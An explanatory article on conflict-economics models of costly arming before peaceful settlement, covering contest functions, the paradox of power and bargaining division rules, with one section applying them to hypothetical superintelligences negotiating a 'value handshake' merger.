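# Costly arming before a peaceful settlement: conflict-economics models and superintelligent rivals

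## Why rivals who expect to settle still arm

Conflict economics studies people, groups and states that can produce things, take them from one another, or bargain while taking remains possible. Most of economics assumes that property is secure and that keeping it secure costs nothing. Without that assumption, two rivals can spend heavily on weapons before dividing a prize, even when both correctly expect to divide it peacefully.

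Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) model this in *Economics of Conflict*. Suppose the two sides divide a prize worth 100 in proportion to their weapons, which cost 1 per unit. If neither side has any, they split the prize evenly and each gets 50. But then either side could buy one unit, hold all the weapons, and net 99, so a situation without weapons can't last. If both buy 10 units instead, each nets 40, but if one side bought 20 while the other stayed at 10, it would get two-thirds of the prize and net about 47.

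Arms spending stops rising at 25 each, where each side nets 25. A side that went on to 35 would net about 23, and one that cut back to 15 would net 22.5. So both stay at 25 and split the prize evenly, as they would have with no weapons at all. Together they have spent half the value of the prize on weapons that nobody used. Yet neither side made a mistake, because each spent the right amount given what the other was going to spend.

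### Guns, butter and what bargaining is for

Economists use "guns" to mean anything a side spends to improve its position in a fight, or in bargaining under the threat of one, and "butter" to mean everything of value that the same resources could have produced instead. Unlike ordinary inputs, such as two farmhands who add to the same harvest, the guns of opposing sides work against each other. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) define conflict as parties choosing costly inputs that combine adversarially in this way. Their definition includes lobbying, litigation, and arming that never leads to a war.

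Adversarial effort isn't always a waste. Skaperdas and Vaidya give the example of sport, where the teams' efforts cancel out on the scoreboard but give the crowd a better match. The guns in the example above only change each side's share and don't benefit anyone else.

Guns affect how a prize is divided even when both sides expect peace. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this in two stages. First, both sides choose their guns simultaneously and independently. Then they negotiate. If they agree, they divide the prize. If they don't, they fight and the winner takes everything. Because either side can start a war alone, neither will accept less than its disagreement point, which is what it could expect to get if bargaining failed and they fought. Another gun raises its owner's disagreement point and lowers the other side's, which shifts the settlement in the owner's favor.

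An armed settlement is a peaceful division that two sides reach after both have armed. The arming loss is the butter they gave up for guns that only shift shares. In the example, each side gives up 25, for a combined loss of 50, but the loss need not fall evenly. In a version of the model where the rivals fight over what they have jointly produced, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that a poorer rival can end up with as much as an equally productive richer one, because the poorer side puts a larger fraction of its resources into guns. A poorer rival may therefore be ambivalent about a world without guns.

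The guns aren't entirely wasted, since they help keep the peace. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that guns also enforce the settlement, because there is no court to do it. But in their example each side's chance of winning a war depends on the ratio of the two sides' guns, so both could halve their guns without changing those chances or the division based on them. Small arsenals, however, are easier to outbuild. When both sides have 25 guns, five more raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. When both have 5, five more raise it to 67%. Both sides would prefer that they both have few guns, but each would then be tempted to build more.

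An arms contract, a binding agreement on how many guns each side may have, would remove the temptation. In the example, a contract for zero guns and an even split would be worth 25 to each side. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that the rivals can't make such a contract because they are under anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above them. They would have to enforce any contract themselves by threatening force, and a contract to give up their guns would remove that threat.

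### Why rivals fight is a different question

Why rivals arm before a settlement is a different question from the better-known puzzle of why they ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave that puzzle its standard form. War is costly, and both sides know this beforehand. Whatever the outcome of a war, both would have done better to agree on it in advance without fighting. So an explanation of war between rational states has to show what kept them from finding such a bargain. Several familiar explanations don't do this. For instance, the fact that nothing prevents war under anarchy doesn't explain why anyone would choose an option that leaves both sides worse off than a deal.

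Fearon accepts two answers and is lukewarm about a third:

- States have private information about their strength or their resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. A state that looks tougher than it is gets a better deal, so its rival can't take its word for anything, and talking may not clear the matter up.
- States can't always commit themselves. A bargain that both prefer to war may be out of reach because one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon traces preventive war to this: what matters is the rising state's inability to bind itself, and its growth alone wouldn't be enough.
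- Some prizes may not divide. Fearon's example is which prince sits on the throne of Spain. He finds this less convincing, because states can usually add side-payments, link the issue to others, or take turns.

The two rivals with the prize of 100 would still spend 25 each on arms if none of these causes were present. In that case, the prize can be divided, each side knows the other's resources, aims and guns, and neither goes back on the division once they have settled. There is no war, but the lack of an enforceable arms contract is enough to make them arm. Private information may change how much they arm, but they would arm without it.

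That lack is also a commitment problem, so the two puzzles are related, but they concern different promises. Fearon's rivals can't rely on a promise to keep the peace or to keep to its terms. The rivals in the example would keep the peace, but they can't commit in advance to not buying guns. By the time they bargain, the guns are a sunk cost, so a settlement can save at most the destruction a war would have added. This is consistent with Fearon's 1995 article, in which he grants that anarchy may well foster arms races and denies only that this explains why the races should end in war.

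Fearon's later paper, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), models the arming itself. Two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also influence how they resolve a set of disputed issues. A state that arms to deter has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so peace is worth less to it and attack looks relatively better. Its rival then has to arm more to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too. This feedback is a different source of the costs of anarchy from the one in the older "security dilemma" argument, which attributes them to peaceful states being unsure of each other's intentions.

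These models assume, rather than derive, that rivals can't make a binding contract not to arm. Skaperdas and Syropoulos write in *Guns, Butter, and Openness* that states arm "presumably because" they can't write complete long-term contracts that would prevent it. That seems a fair presumption for human states, but whether it holds for rivals with much better means of binding themselves is in dispute.

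The expense of staying armed can itself become a reason to fight, because a war that eliminates one side ends that expense. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) include this effect when they compare war and peace in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*. War can destroy, but it also secures the winner's gains and ends later arming, while the parties to a peaceful settlement must renegotiate it under the threat of war.

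### Where the models came from

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into war, in which the agent acts without the consent of the others it affects, and contract, in which it acts with their consent. Economists spent most of the next century studying contract. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, Trygve Haavelmo was the first to model a choice between producing and taking, in 1954. He thought that taking mattered for understanding economic development. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that he was probably also the first economist to use a contest function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from both sides' guns. Haavelmo became famous for his econometrics, but this work had no discernible influence.

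This line of research starts with Jack Hirshleifer, who published an early form of the guns-and-butter model in 1988 and compared different contest functions in 1989. Garfinkel (1990), in *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium*, soon applied the model to nations that meet repeatedly and can threaten to punish each other for arming, and found that such threats generally don't sustain disarmament. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, used it to show that even rivals who meet only once need not end up in open conflict, though their cooperation may amount to one dominating the other.

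In a 1993 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Fearon (2011) complains in *Arming and Arms Races* that the usual contest model leaves out the choice to attack, so either war is certain or goods change hands automatically according to the balance of arms. The example at the start of this section is of the automatic kind, so its peace is assumed. The two-stage version is a better guide to an armed settlement because either side can walk out and fight.

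### The value handshake

Instead of dividing the prize, the rivals could agree to a merger, or "value handshake", in which they hand their resources to a single agent that pursues a weighted combination of their goals. The idea comes from speculation about superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, which might be able to rewrite their own goals and verify that another system had done the same.

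People usually take the definition from a 2018 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which LessWrong's wiki entry *Values handshakes* quotes. The phrase appears earlier in his short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017 with a note that he had written it about five years before. In the story, two superintelligences that don't know which of them is stronger can each adopt the "vector average" of their two sets of values. Since most sets of values aren't directly opposed, both expect to gain.

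In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander (2018) imagines an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting one that wants thumbtacks. Fighting would risk annihilation, leave the winner weak against a third party, and divert resources to "military buildup instead of paperclip production". They could instead each take half the universe, or merge into a new superintelligence that values paperclips and thumbtacks in proportion to the original AIs' strength. If both agree that the paperclip AI would win a war 60% of the time, the new AI would weight paperclips and thumbtacks 60-40. Alexander argues that merging is better than dividing the universe because the merged AI can use each resource for whatever it suits best and presents a united front.

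Alexander counts military buildup as a cost of war, which the merger lets both sides avoid. In the example with the prize of 100, though, it seems to be at least as much a cost of bargaining. If the 60% came from guns, both the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI had a reason to build them before they met, and they may arrive at the merger having already spent what it was supposed to save.

Whether arming helps a side get better terms depends on what "strength" means, and Alexander defines it loosely, adding "or chance of military victory, or whatever". If the weights follow the chance of victory, arming raises a side's weight, but if they follow total resources, it doesn't, because turning steel into missiles doesn't give anyone more steel. Better-armed rivals might refuse weights based on resources, though. Either side can still decline to merge and fight, so no weighting can leave a side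 worse off than its disagreement point.

The older story suggests a third possibility, in which rivals negotiate with weapon designs instead of weapons. Its newly built AI concludes that a stronger one almost certainly exists already, and plans to spend thousands of years building an arsenal powerful enough to win some concessions. Instead of waiting, it immediately opens negotiations with a simulation of the stronger AI and sends it designs for the weapons it hasn't built. If designs count for as much as weapons in such a negotiation, neither side needs to lose resources to arming. The story is fiction and the essay is self-described April Fools' speculation, and neither works out whether a real rival would make concessions in response to designs alone.

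If the weights in a merger follow relative power, whether rivals arm before they merge depends on five choices that every modeler has to make.

- The contest. Some contest functions use the ratio of the two sides' guns and others the difference, and some favour the defender or allow a draw. They also differ in decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in guns raises the chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions in 2006.
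- The division rule, by which a settlement turns guns and disagreement points into shares. The parties might divide according to their chances of winning, as in the example. Or they might first give each side what it could expect from a war and then split evenly whatever peace has saved, a rule under which Garfinkel and Skaperdas find less arming.
- Time. Rivals may meet once or repeatedly, and guns may wear out or pile up. In 2011 Fearon could find no earlier model in which states build arms in successive periods, keep what they have built, and can attack whenever they like.
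- Information. Each side may or may not see the other's guns before it chooses its own, or before it bargains, and it may or may not know what the other side wants.
- Commitment. The rivals may be able to bind themselves to a division, to a merger, or to a limit on guns, and the date of the promise matters as much as its content. Alexander's two superintelligences, one built by humans and the other by aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy, can bind themselves when they meet partway, by which time each has had a long journey in which to arm.

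## Calculating how much rivals arm when arms decide the outcome

Any calculation of how much rivals arm needs a contest function to turn guns into chances of winning. Most of the literature uses the ratio form:

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' guns, p₁ is side 1's chance of winning, and side 2's chance is p₂ = 1 − p₁. The exponent m is decisiveness. For a given m, the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two sides' guns. A side with twice as many guns as its rival wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3.

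We can read m as a measure of how little luck matters. Suppose each side's performance in battle is its guns multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factors follow an exponential distribution, side 1's chance of winning is exactly G₁/(G₁ + G₂), which is the ratio form with m = 1. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes how Jia extended this result to other values of m, with a higher m meaning less noise. As m approaches 0, the outcome becomes pure chance, and as m grows without limit, the side with more guns is certain to win, however small its lead. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) suggests that m was higher in the Thirty Years' War, with its large armies and artillery, than in medieval European wars fought by feudal levies.

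Economists have also derived the ratio form from axioms. The main axiom is that the outcome of a fight between two parties depends only on their own guns, not on any third party's. Jia and colleagues list two other ways to derive the form. One assumes that somebody designs the contest to serve a purpose, which suits a research tournament better than a war. The other derives the formula from the setting itself, for instance from how a judge weighs two parties' evidence.

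The main alternative is the logistic form, where the difference between the two arsenals matters instead of the ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here k does the job that m does in the ratio form. Luck adds to or subtracts from a side's guns instead of multiplying them. The two forms can disagree badly about the same arsenals:

| Guns, side 1 against side 2 | Side 1's chance, ratio form (m = 1) | Side 1's chance, logistic form (k = 0.04) |
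|---|---|---|
| 10 against 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 20 against 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 110 against 100 | 52% | 60% |
| 200 against 100 | 67% | 98% |

In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) expects the ratio form to fit battles under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The logistic form fits better where the loser has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the logistic form, an unarmed side keeps something, because even an unresisted conqueror has to find the spoils and carry them off.

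Both forms treat the two sides alike. To give side 1 an advantage, such as good defensive terrain, modelers weight its guns by a number h between 0 and 1 and the other side's by 1 − h:

p₁ = hG₁ᵐ / (hG₁ᵐ + (1 − h)G₂ᵐ)

With equal guns, side 1 wins with probability h.

### A prize of fixed size

Suppose two sides contest a prize worth S. Guns cost 1 each, and a side pays for its guns whether it wins or loses. Side 1's expected payoff is

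V₁ = p₁S − G₁

Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, so p₁ can be either side 1's chance of winning the whole prize or its guaranteed share. It could also be the weight of side 1's goals in a merger, provided side 1's payoff rises in proportion to that weight.

How many guns should side 1 buy? That depends on how much one more gun would improve its chances. Differentiating the ratio form gives

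gain in p₁ per extra gun = m p₁p₂ / G₁

For a given number of guns, an extra one helps most when the contest is close, because p₁p₂ is largest when both chances are 50%. Multiplying by S gives the extra gun's value, and side 1 should keep buying until that value has fallen to the gun's cost:

m p₁p₂S / G₁ = 1

G₁ = m p₁p₂S

The same steps for side 2 give G₂ = m p₂p₁S, which is the same amount. Equal guns mean equal chances, so p₁ and p₂ are both ½, and each side buys

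G = mS/4

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. With S = 100 and m = 1, each side builds 25 guns, as in the opening example. A 26th gun would raise its owner's chance of winning from 50% to 50.98%, which is worth 0.98 but costs 1. Giving up the 25th would save 1 but lose 1.02.

Together the two sides spend a fraction m/2 of the prize, so they spend less when the contest is noisier. At m = 0.5 they buy 12.5 guns each and keep 37.5. Modelers usually assume that m is at most 1, which Skaperdas and Vaidya explain guarantees an equilibrium in which neither side has to randomize. But the formula for equal rivals holds up to m = 2, where each side spends 50 to win an average of 50 and keeps nothing. Above m = 2, a side would do better to buy no guns, so mS/4 can't be an equilibrium.

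Both sides also arm less when one has an advantage, because extra guns do less to change a result that is nearly settled. The gain per extra gun is still m p₁p₂/G₁ in the weighted form, so both sides still buy the same amount, but now p₁ = h and each buys m h(1 − h)S. At m = 1, if side 1 wins 60% of evenly armed fights, each side buys 24 guns, and they net 36 and 16. If side 1 wins 90%, each buys only 9, and they net 81 and 1.

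### When the prize is what both sides produce

Arming shrinks the prize in the guns-versus-butter case, because the two sides fight over what they produce, but not in the fixed-prize case.

Each side starts with resources R and turns whatever it doesn't spend on guns into butter, one for one. All the butter goes into a common pile:

B = 2R − G₁ − G₂

Side 1's expected payoff is p₁B. An extra gun now has two effects on it. It raises p₁ by m p₁p₂/G₁, as before, and it shrinks the pile by one unit, of which side 1 would have received only the fraction p₁. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

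m p₁p₂B / G₁ = p₁

G₁ = m p₂B

For side 2, G₂ = m p₁B. If one side had more guns, it would also have the better chance of winning, but these two equations would then give it fewer guns than its rival. So the two must have equal guns and equal chances, and G = mB/2. Since B = 2R − 2G, that means G = m(R − G), or

G = mR/(m + 1)

With R = 100 and m = 1, each side spends 50 on guns and 50 on butter. Their combined butter is 100, and each side ends up with 50. If property were secure, each would make 100 units of butter and keep it all.

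Both sides arm heavily here because each extra gun shrinks the pile of butter, but a side that expects half the pile bears only half of that loss. Together they spend 100 to contest 100, compared with 50 in the fixed-prize case with m = 1. This pattern seems fairly general. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) finds that, where the two kinds of model are comparable, rivals tend to spend relatively more on redistribution in the conflict model than in the rent-seeking model, which has a fixed prize.

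However decisive the contest, each side still ends with R/(m + 1), which is always above zero. At m = 3, each would spend 75 of its 100 on guns and end with 25.

### Rich and poor rivals

Now suppose that side 1 has 130 units of resources and side 2 has 70. In this model, the two sides still buy equal numbers of guns, and neither takes more of the pile, because each side's own resources enter the equations G₁ = m p₂B and G₂ = m p₁B only through the total pile. Each side spends m/(m + 1) times the two sides' average resources on guns.

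At m = 1, each side makes 50 guns. That takes 38% of the richer side's 130 units of resources and 71% of the poorer side's 70. The richer side uses the rest to make 80 units of butter and the poorer side 20, and each gets half of the total, or 50 units.

Hirshleifer (1991) named this pattern in *The Paradox of Power*. It is a paradox because one might expect the strong to grow stronger at the expense of the weak. Hirshleifer distinguished a strong form, in which the two sides end up equal, from a weak form, in which the gap between them only narrows. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith returned to the paradox with laboratory tests in a handbook chapter of the same title.

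The strong form holds only if the poorer side has enough resources to match the richer side's guns. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, this requires its resources to exceed a fraction m/(m + 2) of the richer side's, which is one third at m = 1. If the two sides have 160 and 40, the poorer side puts all 40 into guns and would put in more if it had more. The richer side puts about 49 into guns, wins 55% of the time and ends with 61 on average. The poorer side ends with 49 on average, although it has made no butter. The ratio between the two sides falls from four to one to about five to four, which is the weak form.

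A higher m raises the threshold, so the poorer side runs out of resources sooner. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains in relative income only when conflict is decisive enough.

The fixed-prize case has a similar threshold. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, considers two nations that contest an outside prize and pay for their guns from their own resources. At m = 1, a nation's poverty makes no difference until its resources fall below a quarter of the prize. If the prize is 100 and the poorer nation has only 9 to spend, it spends all 9. The richer nation buys 21 guns, wins 70% of the time and nets 49, while the poorer nation nets 21. If the richer nation can't afford 21 guns, both spend everything. Their net winnings are then in proportion to their resources unless one has a fighting advantage, so the paradox of power doesn't arise.

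The notes also make the paradox seem less surprising where it does hold. In the formulas, fighting skill does not depend on wealth, which comes close to assuming that a poor nation can fight as well as a rich one.

The model also assumes that one side's butter is a perfect substitute for the other's. Suppose instead that the two sides' contributions, X₁ and X₂, combine to produce 2√(X₁X₂), so that neither is any use without the other. Two sides with 100 each would still buy 50 guns each and each end with 50. But with resources of 130 and 70, the richer side buys about 58 guns and the poorer about 38, and they split the output 60–40. The poorer side buys fewer because its contribution is scarcer, so diverting a unit of it to guns reduces output more than diverting a unit of the richer side's.

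The result holds for more than one production formula. *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) finds that a larger initial endowment raises a side's share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say that either risk aversion or complementarity in production or consumption is enough to make resources matter for power. So the strong form depends on rather special assumptions, even before the poorer side runs out of money.

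Total spending also depends on risk neutrality. The mS/4 rule implies that rivals spend the same fraction of any prize. Dickson et al. (2020) drop the assumption that every unit of the prize is worth as much as the last. If the prize's marginal value diminishes strongly enough, contestants spend more than the value of a small prize but less than the value of a large one, because they are much more sensitive to losing a little of a small prize than a little of a large one.

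### Why the less productive side wins more often

Differences in productivity have a different effect from differences in wealth. Let a unit of resources make β₁ units of butter in side 1's hands and β₂ in side 2's. A gun still takes one unit of resources on either side, so a gun costs side 1 β₁ units of butter and side 2 β₂ units. The balance of gain and loss becomes

β₁G₁ = m p₂B

β₂G₂ = m p₁B

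Dividing the second equation by the first, and using the fact that p₁/p₂ = (G₁/G₂)ᵐ, gives

G₂/G₁ = (β₁/β₂)^(1/(m + 1))

If side 1 is more productive, the right-hand side of the equation is greater than 1, and side 2 makes more guns. Side 2 gives up less butter for each gun, which economists call a comparative advantage, even though it is no better at making guns.

Suppose side 1 has a productivity of 2 and side 2 has a productivity of 1, with R = 100 each and m = 1. Side 2 then builds √2, or about 1.41, times as many guns as side 1, so side 1's share is 1/(1 + 1.41), or 41%, and side 2's is 59%. If neither side armed, they could make 200 and 100 units of butter, 300 in all. Adding the two balance equations shows that the butter given up for guns, β₁G₁ + β₂G₂, equals mB. At m = 1, the two sides together give up as much butter as they make, so the pile B is half of 300, or 150. Substituting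 this into the equations gives about 44 guns for side 1 and 62 for side 2.

Side 1 makes 112 of the 150 units of butter but gets 62, while side 2 makes 38 and gets 88. Compared with what each would have if property were secure, side 1 loses 138 units and side 2 loses only 12.

With a wider gap in productivity, the less productive side gains from the contest. At productivities of 4 and 1, it buys 83 guns to its rival's 42, takes two thirds of a pile of 250 and ends with 167, compared with the 100 it could have made if property were secure. It would have good reason to reject a treaty that abolished guns and let each side keep what it made, even though the treaty would double total output. To win its agreement, the more productive side would have to offer it a good deal more butter than it could make itself.

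In his 1992 article, Skaperdas stated that, other things being equal, a side's power is inversely related to the value of its resources, measured by their marginal productivity. Standard economic theory implies the opposite about income, because people with secure property earn more when they produce more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect the result to the long period of history when kings, lords and knights lived better than anyone else through coercion rather than production. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas points to the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer, settled states, and to the historian Ibn Khaldun, who based a cyclical theory of history on such conquests, in which the conquerors grow civilized and soft and are then conquered by a new wave of warriors from the steppe.

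These cases are suggestive, but they can't show how often the productive side loses, and Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally. Some productive societies have also been powerful. With a more general production function, the less productive side needn't be the stronger one, though he still sees a strong tendency for improvements in a side's productivity to reduce its power. That tendency disappears in the 2√(X₁X₂) example, where doubling the productivity of side 1's contribution raises total output by 41% but leaves both sides' guns unchanged.

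A side's income can also rise while its share falls. When side 1's productivity rises from 2 to 4, its share falls from 41% to 33%, but its income rises from 62 to 83. For dynamic settings, however, Skaperdas cites work by Gonzalez in which adopting a better technology can lower a country's consumption, in which case the country would reject the technology even if it were free.

The models above treat each side as a single actor. *The paradox of power revisited* models people who fight over resources within their group while cooperating against other groups. Less productive members have the advantage within a group, for the usual reason that they give up less output by arming, but more productive groups have the advantage over other groups because they can mobilize resources for the outside conflict more easily.

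### Whether zero guns could be an equilibrium

As in the opening example, two unarmed sides never stay unarmed under the ratio form, because even the smallest purchase raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Changing the odds that the formula assigns to two unarmed sides doesn't help, because, as *Contest Models of War* points out, a tiny amount of arms would still capture almost the whole prize. Surrender can't be an equilibrium either. If one side stayed unarmed, its rival would need only a tiny amount of arms, and the unarmed side could then easily buy more than that.

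The jump is an artefact of the ratio form. Hirshleifer calls it a crucial flaw, since real rivals sometimes live in peace and sometimes submit. It is unclear whether the arming is an artefact too.

A small change to the formula, one that Jia and colleagues mention as a variant, helps to separate the two. Give each side some fighting capacity c that it has without buying any guns:

p₁ = (G₁ + c) / (G₁ + G₂ + 2c)

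With a capacity of c, the first gun no longer wins everything. For a prize of S, each side buys S/4 − c guns if that number is positive, and none otherwise. If the prize is 100, a capacity of 10 reduces each side's purchases from 25 guns to 15, and a capacity of 25 or more reduces them to zero. So even without the jump from the first gun, rivals still arm if that gun is worth more than it costs.

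Allowing for draws has the same effect. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a form in which a constant added to the denominator leaves some chance that neither side wins, as if nature were a third army of fixed size. If the two sides split the prize evenly after a draw, their expected shares follow the formula above, with c equal to half that constant.

Under the logistic form, an extra gun raises the chance of winning by k p₁p₂, which is at most k/4. With k = 0.04 and S = 100, the first gun is therefore worth exactly its cost of 1, and any further guns are worth less. Hirshleifer uses these numbers to show that both sides can stay at zero guns and keep 50 each. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that for any prize up to 4/k, a side does best by buying no guns, whatever its rival does.

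When the prize exceeds 4/k, this peace breaks down. If the prize is 200, a side facing an unarmed rival would buy 44 guns, win 85% of the time and net 127, compared with 100 if it stayed unarmed. The two sides also can't settle at a moderate level of arms, as they do under the ratio form, because whenever their arsenals are equal, whatever their size, another gun adds 2 to a side's expected winnings and costs 1. Each side wants to stay ahead until the race becomes so expensive that it would rather disarm and accept an unarmed side's small chance of winning. In equilibrium, both choose their arsenals at random, an outcome Ewerhart calls "war".

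If the rivals value the prize differently, two other outcomes are possible. One is submission. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side, which buys 66 guns, and 100 to the other, which buys none. They get 93% and 7% of the prize. The other outcome, which Ewerhart calls "insurgency", can occur when the difference in valuations is smaller. The weaker side may then mostly submit but occasionally attack with more guns than the stronger side has. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, by Ewerhart and Sun, shows that with any number of rivals, at most one arms when luck plays a large enough part.

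Hirshleifer and Ewerhart both think that in real fighting, reinforcements should bring increasing returns while a side is outnumbered and diminishing returns once it is ahead. The logistic form has that property, but in the ratio form returns start to diminish before a side has drawn level, and if m is 1 or less they diminish from the start. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's curves for Second World War battles between Allied and German forces, in which returns start to diminish close to equal strength. Dupuy attributed the small gap from equality to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit. However, the logistic form gives a side with 110 guns against 100 the same odds as a side with 10 against none, which is hard to believe of most wars. Ewerhart notes that several papers have proposed modified forms because the difference form handles changes of scale badly.

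So disarmament can be stable without any agreement, but only while the prize is small relative to the role of luck. Better weapons can end that stability. In the logistic form, making every gun on both sides 25% more effective is equivalent to raising k from 0.04 to 0.05. With a prize of 100, the first gun is then worth 1.25, and two sides that had been content with no guns would both start to buy them.

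## Adding a settlement: how the division rule changes arming

In the calculations so far, guns determined the shares directly, either in a war or through an automatic division. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also apply their two-stage game, in which the two sides first choose guns and then bargain, to the guns-versus-butter model. The sides bargain over all the butter. If they fight instead, the winner takes the fraction φ that survives the war.

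The disagreement points are therefore φp₁B for side 1 and φp₂B for side 2. If the sides have equal guns and war would destroy half the butter, each expects to get a quarter of it from a war. Both would then prefer a 50–50 division, or even a 30–70 one, to fighting.

Modelers solve the game backwards. They first work out how the two sides would settle for any given pair of arsenals, then how many guns each side would build if it foresaw that settlement.

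### Why both sides would rather settle

The simplest reason to settle is that war destroys things. If the two sides divide the butter by their chances of winning, each gets the fraction it would expect from a war, but of a larger total. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, points out that the range of acceptable divisions widens as the losses from war grow relative to the prize. He thinks the losses a nuclear war would cause have helped to prevent one.

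Risk aversion can make a settlement attractive even if war destroys nothing. Suppose each side values an amount of butter at its square root, so that 100 units are worth 10 and 25 units are worth 5. An even chance of winning 100 units is then worth 5, the same as 25 units for certain. Both sides would prefer settlement to war under any division that gives each more than 25 units.

Complementarities between inputs have a similar effect. Suppose the rivals contest 100 units of land, each has 50 workers, and output is the square root of land times workers. If one side wins all the land in a war, it has too few workers for that land and produces about 71 units of output, while the loser has no land and produces nothing. If they split the land evenly, each produces 50 units, for a total of 100.

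Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Skaperdas suggests that whole plains and valleys were worth more under one state because a single state could run their irrigation and transport better. Two rivals might then rather gamble on winning the whole valley than take half each. This hinders an agreement to divide the valley but not a merger, which would keep it under one management.

### Three division rules compared

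Suppose each side has resources of 100, m is 1, and war would destroy half the butter, so φ is 0.5.

If both sides expect a war, side 1 maximizes its expected butter, φp₁B. Destruction reduces what side 1 gains from an extra gun and what it loses by making less butter by the same proportion, so φ doesn't affect how many guns it builds. Each side builds 50 guns, as in the basic model. Together they make 100 units of butter, the war destroys 50, and each side gets 25 on average.

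If the two sides expect to divide the butter in proportion to their chances of winning, side 1 maximizes p₁B. Each side again builds 50 guns, but now each keeps 50 units of butter. The settlement saves the butter that a war would have destroyed, but it doesn't reduce the arming loss.

Alexander's 60–40 merger uses the same rule. If each side's payoff rises in proportion to its weight, rivals who expect such a merger will arm as heavily as those who expect a war.

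Another possibility is to split equally the surplus that peace saves. Side 1 then gets φp₁B plus half of (1 − φ)B, so its share of the butter is

share₁ = φp₁ + ½(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.5, the two sides in effect divide half the butter equally and the other half in proportion to their chances of winning, so guns affect only how that second half is divided.

The gain from an extra gun is therefore φ times what it was in the basic model, and the loss is still side 1's share of one unit of butter. Setting the two equal gives

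φ m p₁p₂B / G₁ = share₁

The two sides are alike, so both chances and both shares are ½, and this becomes G = φmB/2. Substituting B = 2(R − G) gives G = φm(R − G), or

G = φmR/(φm + 1)

Each side builds about 33 guns and ends with R/(φm + 1), or about 67 units of butter.

| What both sides expect | Guns each | Butter each side ends with |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 25 on average |
| Division by chances of winning | 50 | 50 |
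| Equal split of the surplus over war | 33 | 67 |
| A binding ban on guns and an even split | 0 | 100 |

Under the surplus rule, the two sides arm less when war would be more destructive, even though they settle and never suffer the destruction. A gun is useful in bargaining only because it improves what its owner could get by fighting, and a better chance of winning is worth less when war would destroy more of the butter. If war would destroy 90% of the butter, each side would build 9 guns and keep 91 units of butter. If it would destroy 10%, each would build 47 guns and keep 53 units.

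With a prize of fixed size, the surplus rule reduces each side's guns from mS/4 to φmS/4, or from 25 to 12.5 for a prize of 100. Rivals who expected a war would also buy 12.5, because destruction reduces the benefit of a gun but not its cost, which they pay from resources the war doesn't touch. Rivals who expect to divide the prize by their chances of winning therefore buy twice as many guns as rivals who expect to fight, but they still net more, 25 each compared with 12.5.

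Bargaining theory gives more support to splitting the surplus than to dividing by chances of winning, although the latter rule is easier to state. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that when both sides are risk-neutral, every symmetric bargaining solution gives the same division as splitting the surplus. This includes the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. Several models in which the parties take turns making offers also lead to splitting the surplus.

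If splitting the surplus is the right prediction, a merger that creates extra value should reduce arming too. Suppose a merged agent could get 50% more out of the butter than the two sides could separately. A war would then leave a third of what the merger would yield, instead of half, so φ in the formula would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Each side would build 25 guns instead of 33. This assumes the sides split the gains from merging equally. If they set all the weights by their chances of winning, each would still build 50 guns.

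### Rules that give less weight to threats

The symmetric rules all give the same division when the sides can trade off their payoffs one for one, as they can with butter. They may give different divisions when the sides share land, because an acre is worth more to a side that has little of it. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) uses this difference to compare three rules. In its model, each side splits its human capital between guns and labour, then makes butter with the labour and its share of some contested land. War destroys nothing, but the winner takes all the contested land.

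The division rules depend on each side's threat payoff, which is what it expects from a war, and its ideal payoff, which is the most it could get if the other side accepted a deal no better than war.

- The split-the-surplus rule gives both sides the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- The equal-sacrifice rule makes both sides fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain each could have hoped for.

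When the two sides are identical, all three rules give each side half the land. But Anbarci and colleagues prove that the sides arm most under split-the-surplus, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Both sides therefore prefer equal sacrifice, because they get the same land with fewer guns.

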